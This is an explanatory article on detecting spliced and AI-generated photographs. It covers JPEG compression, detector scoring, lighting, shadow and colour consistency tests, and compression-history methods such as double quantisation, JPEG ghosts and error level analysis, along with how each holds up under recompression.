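# Detecting GAN-generated and spliced images, and how forgery detectors hold up under JPEG compression

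## What counts as a fake photograph, and what does JPEG compression do to one?

Image forensics is the study of whether a photograph records what it appears to record. The two broad kinds of fake are pictures assembled from real photographs and pictures made wholly or partly by a generative model (a neural network trained to produce images). Most pictures arrive for examination as JPEG files. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which is where much of the evidence of forgery is found.

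A well-documented fake of the older kind dates from early 2004, when John Kerry was leading the race for the Democratic presidential nomination. A picture spread online that showed him on a speakers' platform at an anti-war rally with Jane Fonda, the actress known for her support of North Vietnam. A caption credited the Associated Press. Snopes' *John Kerry* (2004), a fact-checking page, traced the picture to two photographs, one of Kerry taken by Ken Light in Mineola, New York, on 13 June 1971, and one of Fonda taken by Owen Franken in Miami Beach in August 1972. Somebody had cut Fonda out of the second and pasted her beside Kerry in the first.

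An anti-Kerry campaigner named Sampley told reporters that he had suspected at once that the picture was fake and had kept it off his own website, but had still sent it to six friends, according to Mail & Guardian's *Republican dirty tricks used doctored photo of Kerry* (2004). The picture was exposed as a fake within weeks, but the forensics researcher Hany Farid argues in *Photo Forensics* (2015) that this did not undo the harm, because the fake kept drawing attention to Kerry's anti-war past.

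Ken Light could show that the picture of Kerry and Fonda together was forged because he still had the negative of his original. By then, one website was claiming that the original was the hoax and that somebody had edited Fonda out of it. Few disputed pictures come with a negative, so an examiner usually has only the pixels and the file. Even a perfect analysis of those can't verify the caption. A genuine photograph of Kerry and Fonda, seated some rows apart in the same audience, was circulating at the same time, and no test of its pixels could have shown whether the text beside it was fair.

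### The kinds of fake

The Kerry picture is a splice, meaning that part of one photograph was pasted into another. Columbia University's *Passive-blind Image Forensic*, the page of an early research project that used this picture as its example, uses the word only when the edges aren't softened after pasting. Most later work also includes retouched splices, and this wider definition is more useful because a skilled forger will blend the edges.

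A copy-move forgery looks similar to a splice, but the pasted region comes from the same image. A forger might duplicate part of a crowd to make it look larger, or cover a person with grass from the same lawn. The pasted pixels share the camera, lighting and compression history of their surroundings, so a test that looks for mismatches between the two has much less to detect. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari (2024), in *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics*, list splicing and copy-move beside resampling (scaling or rotating a region) and retouching, and note that forgers often combine them. A spliced figure usually needs resizing to fit and retouching to hide the seam.

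No part of a wholly generated image came from a camera, so it has no original and no boundary between real and fake regions.

AI edits of real photographs fall between splices and fully generated images. The user marks a region, or describes a change in words, and a generative model fills in new content to match the rest. As in a splice, a real scene surrounds a false object, but the model generates that object rather than copying it from another photograph. Some tools also pass the whole picture through the model, which leaves faint marks of generation on areas that look untouched and makes it hard to say which part is fake.

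Detection gives one verdict for the whole image, real or fake, while localisation marks the altered pixels. Only detection makes sense for a wholly generated picture. For a splice, an editor will usually want the location as well, because a person can then inspect the marked region.

All of this is what Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari call passive forensics. It relies on traces, which are measurable patterns that cameras, edits and compressors leave in the pixels anyway. The active alternative is for the camera to insert a watermark or digital signature when it takes the picture. Research moved to passive methods because most cameras don't do this.

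### How a GAN and a diffusion model make an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, typically by enlarging a very small grid of values layer by layer. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts D to raise the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images. The next step adjusts G to lower the second average, which falls when D gives generated images a higher probability of being real. After many rounds, the user discards the discriminator and keeps the generator, which makes a new image from each new z in a single pass. The repeated enlargement matters to forensics because it can leave regular patterns in the pixels.

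A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε, x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε, where a runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a fraction of that prediction, and repeats, for a few steps or as many as a thousand. A text prompt, supplied at each step, guides the result. Many of these models run the whole process on a compact representation of the image, which a separate decoder then expands to full size, so they involve enlargement as well.

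### JPEG, step by step

The JPEG procedure has changed little since the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, published it in *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992).

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values (R, G, B) into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr. Hamilton (1992), in *JPEG File Interchange Format*, gives the usual formula for brightness, Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, in which green has the largest weight. Cb is (B − Y)/1.772 + 128, which measures how far blue departs from that brightness, and Cr is (R − Y)/1.402 + 128, which does the same for red.

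Next, the encoder reduces the resolution of the colour components, Cb and Cr, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness. Debian's *jcparam.c*, a copy of the settings file from the Independent JPEG Group's encoder, halves the resolution of both components in each direction by default. Four pixels then share one Cb value and one Cr value, so the picture needs an average of 1.5 numbers per pixel instead of three.

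The encoder then cuts each component into blocks of 8 by 8 values, shifts them so that they centre on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The transform rewrites 64 pixel values s(x, y) as 64 coefficients S(u, v), each of which gives the amount of one spatial frequency in the block:

S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Both sums run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 when its argument is zero and 1 otherwise. The coefficient at u = v = 0 is eight times the block's average brightness. As u and v rise, the coefficients describe finer ripples, up to u = v = 7, where the pattern is close to a checkerboard of single pixels. At this stage, the inverse transform would still return the original block, apart from tiny numerical errors.

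JPEG loses information during quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by the matching entry in a table of 64 step sizes, Q(u, v), and rounds the result to the nearest integer. The decoder multiplies that integer by the same step size, which does not recover what the rounding removed.

The ITU standard gives an example quantization table for brightness, derived from tests of what viewers notice, but does not require any particular table. The Independent JPEG Group's encoder adopted the example. Its steps are small for coarse patterns (16 for the block average, 11 for the slowest horizontal ripple) and large for fine ones (99 for the finest, which is nearly a checkerboard). The encoder's quality factor (QF) scales the whole table. At QF 50 the encoder uses the printed values. Above 50 it multiplies them by (200 − 2 × QF) per cent, which is 50 per cent at the default QF of 75 and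 20 per cent at QF 90. Below 50 it multiplies them by 5000/QF per cent, so QF 25 doubles every step. The standard does not define this scale, so another program's "quality 90" may mean something else.

Suppose a block has a coefficient of 40 at the highest frequency and another of the same size at the lowest nonzero horizontal frequency.

| Coefficient of 40 at | QF | Step | 40 ÷ step | Stored integer | Value after decoding |
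|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest frequency | 90 | 20 | 2.00 | 2 | 40 |
| Highest frequency | 75 | 50 | 0.80 | 1 | 50 |
| Highest frequency | 50 | 99 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Slowest horizontal ripple | 90 | 2 | 20.00 | 20 | 40 |
| Slowest horizontal ripple | 75 | 6 | 6.67 | 7 | 42 |
| Slowest horizontal ripple | 50 | 11 | 3.64 | 4 | 44 |

The fine pattern is intact at QF 90, a quarter too strong at QF 75, and gone at QF 50. The coarse pattern's strength is never off by more than a tenth. In general, JPEG rounds a coefficient to zero when its magnitude is less than half its quantization step. At QF 50, this removes any highest-frequency coefficient with a magnitude below 49.5, which corresponds to a ripple of up to about 12 grey levels out of 255 in the pixels. That is large compared with the traces that many forensic methods look for.

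In the last step, the encoder stores the integers without losing any information. It reads each block in a zigzag from coarse detail to fine, so that the zeros collect in long runs at the end, and gives common values short codes. It also writes the quantisation table into the file, because the decoder needs it.

### What this does to the evidence

Many traces are weak, fine-grained patterns, such as the noise a camera's sensor adds to every picture, the regularities left when a generator enlarges an image, or the unnaturally sharp edge of a pasted object. These patterns depend heavily on the coefficients that JPEG rounds in the largest steps. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari describe a test on more than a million images in which lower image quality made the camera's noise fingerprint harder to extract accurately. They also describe a separate study which concluded that the fingerprint could not identify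 the source camera of pictures shared on social media.

Compression damages some parts of an image more than others. A strong edge or a rough texture produces fine-detail coefficients well above half a quantisation step, which survive in some form, while a block of clear sky may lose every coefficient except its average. The average changes little, because even at QF 50 its step of 16 corresponds to only two grey levels. Evidence that extends over many blocks, such as the way light falls across a face, should therefore survive compression better than evidence that depends on neighbouring pixels.

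Saving the file again at a higher quality does not restore lost detail, because a coefficient that has become zero stays at or near zero. Platforms that recompress uploads can only remove more. But compression also leaves a trace. Every decoded coefficient is a multiple of its quantization step, so a picture compressed twice with different steps can carry a pattern that reveals a splice.

### How researchers score a detector

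Most detectors output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as fake. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a detector scores eight images. The four fakes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four real images score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. The detector labels three fakes and three real images correctly, so its accuracy is 6/8, or 75 per cent. The real image at 0.7 is a false positive, meaning a real photograph labelled fake, and the false positive rate is one in four. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. Columbia University's project tested 933 authentic and 912 spliced image blocks, and reported 62 per cent accuracy for its basic splicing features and 72 per cent for an improved set. Answering "authentic" every time would have scored just under 51 per cent.

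AUC is the area under the curve that plots fakes caught against false positives at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one threshold. It equals the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. The fake scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

Average precision (AP) also uses only the ranking. Going down the list from the highest score, we record at each fake the share of images so far that are fake, which gives 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. AP is the mean of these shares, 0.85. Unlike AUC, it depends on the proportion of real to fake images. With ten copies of each real image in the test, the AUC stays at 0.81 and the AP drops to 0.60.

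The common pixel-level measure of localisation is F1. If a forger altered 100 pixels and the detector marks 150, 75 of them correctly, its precision (the share of marked pixels that are truly altered) is 0.5 and its recall (the share of altered pixels marked) is 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6. F1 is low if either number is low, so a detector cannot score well by marking the whole picture when the forged region is small.

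These measures can give very different results for the same compressed images. Suppose recompression halves all eight scores. The ranking does not change, so the AUC stays at 0.81 and the AP at 0.85. But every score is now below 0.5, so the detector labels all eight images real and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A high AUC after compression means some threshold would still separate most fakes from most real images, but someone checking a single picture of unknown history cannot tell from that picture where the threshold should now be.

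## Can inconsistent lighting reveal a splice?

When a forger pastes a person into a new scene, the person keeps the lighting of the original photo. Johnson and Farid (2005) point out in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in lighting* that this lighting is often difficult to match to the new scene, and they propose measuring the direction of the light on each person from a single image.

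Most viewers will not notice the mismatch. People can detect small changes in light direction on simple objects in a laboratory, but they do much worse with ordinary scenes. For *Exposing Digital Image Forgeries by Illumination Color Classification*, de Carvalho, Riess and colleagues (2013) built DSO-1, a dataset of 100 untouched photographs of people and 100 with at least one extra person inserted. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort the images. The workers recognised 90.9 per cent of the real photographs but only 38.3 per cent of the splices, less than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. They could use any clue, so the experiment measures how well people notice splices in general, not bad lighting in particular.

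### Estimating the direction of the light

A matte surface looks brightest where it faces the light and darkens as it turns away. If the light is far off, it reaches every point from the same direction, and the brightness I of a point on the lit side is

I = N · L + A

Here N is the surface normal, an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface. L is an arrow that points towards the light and is longer when the light is stronger. A is the ambient light, which reaches every point equally. The product N · L is largest when the two arrows point the same way.

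A single photograph does not show which way most of a surface faces, so Johnson and Farid used only the object's outline. Where a cheek or a shoulder curves out of sight, the surface is side-on to the camera, so its normal lies flat in the picture, at right angles to the outline. An examiner can therefore find the normals along the outline by tracing it. The formula becomes I = Nₓ Lₓ + Nᵧ Lᵧ + A, which has three unknowns, and three points that face different ways are enough to solve it.

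Suppose the outline of a face has points with normals at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, counting anticlockwise from the right of the picture, and that their brightness values are 130, 149.5 and 140. Then:

Lₓ + A = 130

0.707 Lₓ + 0.707 Lᵧ + A = 149.5

Lᵧ + A = 140

Substituting Lₓ = 130 − A and Lᵧ = 140 − A into the middle equation gives 190.9 − 0.414 A = 149.5, so A is 100 and L is (30, 40). The light therefore comes from the upper right, 53 degrees above the horizontal. A real outline has hundreds of points with inexact measurements, so the examiner looks for the values that fit best overall. If each row of a matrix M holds (Nₓ, Nᵧ, 1) for one point and b lists the brightness values, the least-squares answer is (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb, which minimises the total squared difference between the formula and the measurements.

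Suppose a second person in the picture has brightness values of 140, 149.5 and 130 at normals of 90, 135 and 180 degrees. The same calculation gives L = (−30, 40), which puts the light at 127 degrees. The two light directions are 74 degrees apart. One distant light cannot produce both, so the second person does not fit the scene.

The outline gives only the part of the light's direction that lies in the picture plane. If one person is lit from the front left and another from the back left, the two estimates can agree.

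### Where the assumptions fail

The formula requires the whole outline to reflect light equally well, but a person's outline can include both skin and clothing, which can reflect different amounts of light. Suppose the point at 90 degrees in the first example lies on a dark collar that reflects half as much light as skin, so its brightness is 70 instead of 140. The equations now put the light at 31 degrees instead of 53 and give a negative value for the ambient light, which is impossible.

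Riess, Pfaller and Angelopoulou (2015) measured this error in *Reflectance Normalization in Illumination-Based Image Manipulation Detection*. They photographed ten people in a windowless room with the main lamp at 0, 45 or 90 degrees, then estimated its direction with a later version of Johnson and Farid's method, which uses five coefficients to describe several lights at once. With outlines of a single material, the median error was 10.7 degrees, and 25 of the 30 estimates fell within 22.5 degrees of the truth. With outlines that mixed materials, such as skin and a black T-shirt, the median error rose to 40.2 degrees, and only 10 estimates fell within 22.5 degrees.

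Their remedy relies on the fact that two points facing the same way should be equally bright. The program searches for a multiplier for each material that makes them so (2 for the collar above), which brought the median error on mixed outlines down to 12.6 degrees. That is still too large for a gap of 20 degrees between two people to mean much, but a gap of 74 degrees is worth taking seriously.

The lamps in that room stood only about 1.5 metres from the subjects, which breaks the assumption of a distant light. Riess and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why their results were worse than those Johnson and Farid had reported. A nearby lamp can cause a worse error in an ordinary photograph. If two people sit on either side of a table lamp, light reaches them from opposite directions, and the test will wrongly suggest a splice.

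Shiny surfaces are a problem because the position of a highlight depends on the camera's position as well as on the light. Shadows are also a problem, since a crease in a sleeve or the shade of a hat changes the brightness without changing the surface normal. An examiner has to leave out the affected parts of the outline, and the rest may not face in enough different directions to give a stable estimate.

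### Using the whole surface

The outline is a small and fragile part of the evidence, so *Gradient-Based Illumination Description for Image Forgery Detection* (Matern, Riess and Stamminger, 2019) uses the whole visible surface instead. Its method computes the gradient at each pixel, which points in the direction in which the image brightens fastest. On a matte sphere under one distant light, the average gradient points towards the light. A human body is less regular, but most of it bulges outwards, and the average tolerates a good deal of irregularity. On a computer model of a Buddha statue with many folds and hollows, the method estimated light directions of 45, 90 and 135 degrees as 55.2, 90.3 and 128.6 degrees.

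Some arrows are unrelated to the light, such as those on the border between a shirt and a neck. These tend to be long, so the program discards any arrow more than one standard deviation longer than average and gives the rest the same length so that only direction counts. To compare two people, it measures the angle between their average arrows, both for the whole figure and for each quarter of it, and how similar their spreads of directions are. It also checks whether the arrows converge on the middle of the figure, which indicates a light near the camera, or point outwards, which indicates lights on several sides. A logistic regression model combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. A separate neural network finds the people, so the procedure can run without an examiner.

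The outline method works slightly better than the gradient method under ideal conditions. On laboratory pictures of about 1,000 objects, it distinguished the same lighting from different lighting with an AUC of 0.728, against 0.708 for gradients. On pairs of people from ordinary photographs, its AUC was only 0.589, while gradients reached 0.716. Even 0.716 is modest, but the test was harsh because Matern and colleagues counted any two people from different photographs as having different light, and some of those pairs must have had similar light by chance.

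### The colour of the light

Light also varies in colour. Daylight is bluer than the light of a household bulb, so a pasted person may have a slightly different tint from everybody else. To make an illuminant map, a program divides the picture into patches of nearly uniform colour, estimates the colour of the light on each patch, and paints the patch that colour.

The formulas for the estimate are in Carvalho, Riess and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Photograph Manipulation Through Color Constancy Analysis and Feature Engineering*, an earlier version of the 2013 study. One starts from the idea that the world is grey on average, so that any tint in the average comes from the light. If the red, green and blue values of a patch average 150, 120 and 90, the estimated light is 42 per cent red, 33 per cent green and 25 per cent blue. The general version, which the program computes for each colour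 separately, is

k e = ( ∫ |∂ⁿf(x)/∂xⁿ|ᵖ dx )^(1/p)

where f is the slightly blurred picture, e is the colour of the light and k is a scaling factor. With n = 0 and p = 1 this is the plain average. Setting n to 1 averages the changes between neighbouring pixels instead, which stops one large area of a single colour from dominating, and a larger p gives more weight to the strongest changes.

The other formula relies on highlights. A highlight has the colour of the light source itself, so the shinier a pixel is, the closer its colour comes to that of the light. For blue, the relation is

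blue share of pixel = m / (R + G + B) + blue share of light

where m depends on the positions of the light, the surface and the camera. Suppose that one pixel has a total brightness of 200 and is 25 per cent blue, and a shinier neighbour has a total of 400 and is 27.5 per cent blue. If m is the same for both, the only solution is a light that is 30 per cent blue. Real pixels are noisy, so the program makes this estimate on many small patches and takes a majority vote.

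Both estimates depend heavily on what the surface is made of. A patch of a red jumper, for example, will suggest a red lamp under any ordinary light. De Carvalho and colleagues therefore compared only faces. Skin varies much less from person to person than materials vary across a whole scene, so the errors on two faces should be similar.

In their procedure, a person draws a box around each face, and the program cuts the boxed areas out of two illuminant maps, one from each formula. It describes the texture and edges in each area, then joins the descriptions for every possible pair of faces. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes, labels each pair as consistent or inconsistent, and another classifier combines the results from the different maps and descriptions. One inconsistent pair is enough to label the photograph a forgery. Six people make 15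 pairs, so wrongly labeling just one of them inconsistent turns an authentic group photograph into a false positive.

On DSO-1, the combined classifier had an AUC of 0.863. After training on DSO-1, it had an AUC of 0.826 on DSI-1, a set of 25 real and 25 doctored pictures from the internet. The paper's abstract reports these as detection rates of 86 and 83 per cent, but AUC is not the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The classifier correctly identified 67 per cent of the DSO-1 splices, which is still far better than the human workers did. Its performance depends on carefully drawn face boxes. An automatic face detector found every face in only 65 per cent of the pictures. On those pictures, the AUC was 0.78 with boxes whose corners were marked by hand and 0.63 with automatic boxes, which were bigger and included some background.

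The colour of the light may explain only part of this success. The same team tested two older methods that compare estimated light colours more directly, and these classified between 53 and 57 per cent of DSO-1 images correctly, where guessing would give 50. The improvement came with the texture and edge descriptions, and the team acknowledged that noise or retouching can produce an edge in an illuminant map, as can a change of light. Matern and colleagues add that many of the DSO-1 splices use people photographed with a frontal flash, which makes the lighting on them similar. The classifier may therefore be responding partly to traces of editing that show up in the map. If so, the DSI-1 result suggests that forgeries by many different people share those traces.

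Later work made the classifier stronger without settling whether it relies on lighting or on other traces of editing. *Illumination Inconsistency Sleuthing for Exposing Composition Telltales in Digital Images*, a summary of Carvalho's doctoral thesis by Carvalho, Pedrini and Rocha, describes a version that computes 54 descriptions of colour, shape and texture and selects the best combination. It was 94 per cent accurate, 15 percentage points above the 2013 method. *Image Splicing Detection Through Illumination Inconsistencies and Deep Learning*, by Pomari, Ruppert and colleagues (2018), replaces these hand-designed descriptions with features that ResNet-50, a 50-layer neural network already trained on another task, extracts from the illuminant map. A support vector machine then classifies the image from those features. If the image is classified as fake, the method traces which parts of the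 map most influenced the network's last layers and marks that region as the forgery. But a network that learns its own features from the map is, if anything, freer to use editing traces unrelated to lighting.

### Shadows, perspective and eyes

An examiner can check cast shadows with little more than a ruler. Farid explains the method using a lamppost. The examiner picks a point on the edge of the shadow, finds the point on the lamppost that cast it, and draws a line through both. That line must pass through the light. Lines from other objects should all meet at the same place, which may be far outside the frame. This works for sunlight too, because perspective makes the nearly parallel rays converge in the picture, as it does with railway tracks. If the scene clearly has a single light and one person's line misses the meeting point, somebody has probably altered the picture.

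The matching point is often hard to find, for example on a rounded head, but the examiner can instead use any point inside the shadow. Some part of the object must block the light from that point, so the light lies somewhere in the wedge between the lines from the point to the object's two edges. Each further shadow adds a wedge. If no place in the picture plane lies inside all the wedges, a single light could not have produced the scene. Wide wedges rule out little, so a picture that passes the test may still be a forgery.

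Perspective allows similar checks. Edges that are parallel in the scene, such as the tops and bottoms of a row of windows, should meet at one vanishing point in the image. Another check uses the principal point, where the camera's line of sight meets the picture, which is near the centre of an uncropped photograph. Irises are almost perfectly circular, so analysts can estimate the principal point from the ellipses that a person's two irises form in the image. If a forger moves the person sideways, the estimated point moves too. Some neural networks that locate splices also use 3-D geometry.

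Eyes also reflect the light source as a small white glint. The glint forms where the eye's surface faces halfway between the camera and the light, so if the surface there points 20 degrees away from the camera, the light is 40 degrees away from the camera. Unlike an outline, a glint gives the light's direction in three dimensions. A classifier that compares glints across faces was right about 70 per cent of the time on 60 real and 60 composite pictures, according to Carvalho and colleagues' thesis summary. The method works only if the eyes are visible and sharp.

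### Generated images

A wholly generated image has no second set of lighting conditions to find, but lighting tests can still expose it if the generator makes mistakes. The relation between an object, its shadow and the light is simple geometry, but Farid, in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, calls it "deceptively difficult to get just right" in a manipulated or synthesised image. This is plausible because GANs and diffusion models aren't directly trained to make shadow lines meet. But measuring how useful the shadow test is, rather than reasoning from how the models work, would require counting how often it fails on generated and real images, and repeating the count for each new generator.

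The automatic methods apply to fewer images. The gradient method compares objects with each other, so it needs at least two prominent ones that are not flat. It therefore cannot check a generated portrait of one person. Matern and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for pictures in which a forger has filled in a region to hide something.

### Do lighting cues survive compression and resizing?

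The best measurements come from Matern and colleagues, who assembled 450 photographs, each showing two people. In 150 of them, one person came from a different photograph. They shrank and compressed the pictures, then tested four lighting methods and two detectors that measure statistical differences between regions: SpliceBuster (2015), which examines noise, and a 2018 neural network that relates statistical patterns to camera metadata. The figures are AUCs, and the pixel sizes refer to the longer side.

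| Method | 1280 pixels | 960 pixels, QF 70 | 600 pixels, QF 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients over the whole surface | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.772 |
| Estimated 3-D shape and shading | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.709 |
| Outline | 0.636 | 0.647 | 0.618 |
| Outline, corrected for materials | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.614 |
| SpliceBuster | 0.726 | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| 2018 neural network | 0.698 | 0.534 | 0.483 |

The lighting methods score almost the same even at a quality that visibly spoils a photograph, while both statistical detectors drop almost to chance. For light direction, this supports the claim that physical evidence survives better than pixel statistics. The table does not separate the effect of JPEG from that of resizing. But the gradient program reduces every picture to 640 pixels before it starts, so shrinking a picture to 960 pixels removes almost nothing it would have used. Its steady score therefore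 mostly shows that it tolerates JPEG compression. Resizing may explain much of the drop in the statistical detectors' scores.

An AUC of 0.77 is also not very high, since a real photograph gets a more suspicious score than a splice in about 23 per cent of pairs. Nobody tried to match the lighting in these forgeries, and a forger who chose a donor photograph with similar light could defeat the method even without compression.

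The equally sharp contrast on DSO-1 is less informative, because the gradient method was already near chance and had little accuracy to lose. After resizing to 960 pixels and compression at QF 70, SpliceBuster's AUC fell from 0.803 to 0.530, while the gradient method's went from 0.555 to 0.565. On a third dataset, which contains many kinds of manipulation, the gradient method found a suitable pair of objects in only 35 per cent of the images and had an AUC of 0.538.

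The colour method is much less robust. When de Carvalho and colleagues recompressed DSO-1 at QF 90, 80 and 70, the detection rates were 69, 64 and 63.5 per cent. These rates can't be compared with the AUC of 0.863, which is a different measure. The thesis summary implies an accuracy of about 79 per cent for the same method on unprocessed pictures, so even mild compression seems to have lowered accuracy by around ten percentage points. Added noise reduced the rate to 59 per cent, and random changes of brightness or contrast reduced it to 61.5 per cent. The team thinks the edges of JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks interfere with the division into patches. The classifier uses fine texture and edges in a map of the light's colour, which are much easier to disturb than the overall colour.

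The case for shadow and perspective tests rests on geometry rather than measured detection rates. If a platform shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, an 800-pixel shadow line becomes 200 pixels long, and misplacing one end by a pixel turns it by only 0.3 degrees. A 40-pixel-wide iris shrinks to 10 pixels, so the same error is a tenth of its width. Long shadow lines should therefore survive sharing well, while tests that depend on the shape of an iris or the position of a glint probably won't.

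## What does the compression history of a file reveal about tampering?

When a forger opens a JPEG, pastes something into it and saves the result as a JPEG, the original part of the picture has been compressed twice. The pasted part has a different compression history, since it may never have been a JPEG before, or it may come from a file with different compression settings or differently aligned 8 by 8 blocks. Tests for this difference don't require knowledge of the scene, so they also work on pictures without people or shadows.

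### Gaps left by two roundings

Suppose the quantisation step for one DCT coefficient is 5 at the first save and 3 at the second. The Independent JPEG Group's encoder uses these steps for the lowest non-zero horizontal frequency at QF 77 and QF 86. After the first save, the coefficient can only be a multiple of 5. The second save divides this value by 3 and rounds again.

| Value after the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
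|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Stored integer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

No block stores a 1, 4, 6 or 9, so a histogram of this coefficient over the whole picture has gaps. A region saved only once, with a step of 3, fills every bin because its coefficients could take any value before rounding.

The general formula comes from Lin, He and colleagues (2009), in *Fast, automatic and fine-grained tampered JPEG image detection via DCT coefficient analysis*. With a first step q₁ and a second step q₂, the number of original values that end up in bin b is

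n(b) = q₁ ( ⌊(q₂/q₁)(b + ½)⌋ − ⌈(q₂/q₁)(b − ½)⌉ + 1 )

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. For steps of 5 and 3, n(4) is 0 and n(5) is 5. The pattern repeats every q₁/gcd(q₁, q₂) bins, where gcd is the greatest common divisor, so here it repeats every five.

Lin and colleagues pointed out that the suspicious region of a picture is the one without such gaps. Earlier researchers had suggested that a picture with gaps might be a forgery, but Lin's group noted that people often save genuine photographs twice. A pasted region usually lacks the gaps even if it came from a JPEG, because its old blocks rarely line up with the new ones. Blocks on the seam lack them too, since they mix old and new pixels.

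One coefficient is weak evidence, because a pasted block still has about a 3 in 5 chance of landing in a filled bin. If six coefficients behaved the same way, the chance of all six landing in filled bins would be (3/5)⁶, or about 5 per cent. The program therefore combines the evidence from many frequencies into a map of probabilities, one for each block.

In the first tests, the average detection rate was only about 60 per cent. Students had made 10,000 test pictures from 50 photographs, half of them authentic, and saved every picture twice so that gaps alone would not identify the forgeries. Bianchi and Piva (2012), in *Image Forgery Localization via Block-Grained Analysis of JPEG Artifacts*, improved on this by estimating the first quantisation step and allowing for the small errors introduced when the decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers. In pictures with half the area saved at QF 70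 and then QF 80, the AUC for distinguishing twice-saved blocks from the rest rose from 0.686 with the older method to 0.988.

Most such tests used only quality factors that were multiples of 5 or 10. *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes* (Korus, 2018) also tested the values in between, from 80 to 100, on 4,620 images made from 220 realistic forgeries. Two kinds of detector best separated altered from authentic areas, one using the coefficient histograms described above and the other using the first digits of the coefficients. In a picture saved once, these digits follow a smooth law, with 1 the most common and 9 the rarest, but they depart from it after a second save.

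### Blocks that do not line up

A region cut from a JPEG keeps the block pattern of its original file. That pattern lines up with the new file's pattern only if the forger places the region a multiple of 8 pixels from its original position, both horizontally and vertically. With random placement, the chance of this is 1 in 64.

Strong compression leaves faint steps in brightness where blocks meet. Some detectors filter the image to bring out these steps, then look for places where they break off or shift. Korus found that two such detectors separated altered from authentic areas poorly. But all of his forgeries kept the original block grid, so there was no shift to find.

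Bianchi and Piva search the DCT coefficients instead. Their program divides the picture into blocks at each of the 63 other possible offsets and recomputes the DCT. At the right offset, coefficients from the pasted region cluster around multiples of their old quantisation step. In one realistic forgery, the resulting map showed a pasted pyramid, but also some false alarms in the sky, where there was little detail to measure.

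The method needs a large region to work on. With a first save at QF 60 and a second at QF 90, the program chose the wrong offset in 1 per cent of pictures when the off-grid area covered half the image, but in 82 per cent when it covered a sixteenth. A shifted grid across the whole picture is not evidence of forgery, since cropping a JPEG and saving it again can produce one.

### JPEG ghosts

JPEG compression rounds values, and rounding a value to the nearest multiple of 6 changes nothing if it is already a multiple of 6. Farid used this fact in 2009 to find pasted regions. The examiner resaves the suspect picture at many qualities and subtracts each copy from the original. The pasted region changes least at the quality it was previously saved at, where it appears as a dark patch, or ghost.

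For example, a forger might paste a figure from a QF 75 file into a photograph and save the result at QF 90. At the lowest nonzero horizontal frequency, JPEG rounds coefficients to multiples of 6 at QF 75 and to multiples of 2 at QF 90. If the figure's old blocks line up with the new ones, its coefficients are already multiples of 6, and the final save leaves them unchanged because 6 is a multiple of 2. Coefficients elsewhere in the picture can be any multiple of 2. When the examiner resaves the picture at QF 75, the figure's coefficients stay the same, while those around it change by 0, 2 or −2, an average squared change of about 2.7.

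If the old and new blocks don't line up, the examiner has to repeat the procedure at other offsets. Thirty qualities at 64 offsets make 1,920 difference images, so later researchers automated the search. The final save must also be fine enough to preserve the ghost. Singh, Singh and Chakraborty (2021), in *An Image Forensic Technique Based on JPEG Ghosts*, report a version that works for every combination of qualities in the pasted region and its surroundings. But they saved all their composites at QF 100, where every quantization step is 1, so the final save erased almost nothing.

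### Error level analysis

Error level analysis is close to a ghost test with a single setting. A program resaves the picture at one fixed quality, such as 75, and displays the difference between the two versions. Areas that have been JPEG-compressed several times change little and look dark, while a freshly edited area tends to change more and look bright. Neal Krawetz presented the method at conferences between 2007 and 2010. According to FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site's predecessor, a free website launched in 2010, introduced millions of people to photo forensics.

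Anyone can produce an error level analysis (ELA) image in seconds, but interpreting it is much harder. Sharp edges and rough textures lose more in each save than a plain wall does, so they look bright even in an untouched photograph. FotoForensics' *Tutorial* says an examiner should compare edges only with other edges, and surfaces with similar surfaces. Photoshop automatically sharpens edges when it saves a JPEG, which makes them brighter still, even if the user only wanted a smaller copy. A pasted region can also look darker than its surroundings if its quality is lower, although most users look for brighter regions.

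On its page about common mistakes, FotoForensics' *Tutorial* describes people posting "It's real!" or "It's fake!" when the result reflects only a low-quality file. It gives the example of a white line around a person's hair that stops at the body. Somebody may have pasted the head on, but selective sharpening or a strong contrast between hair and background would look the same.

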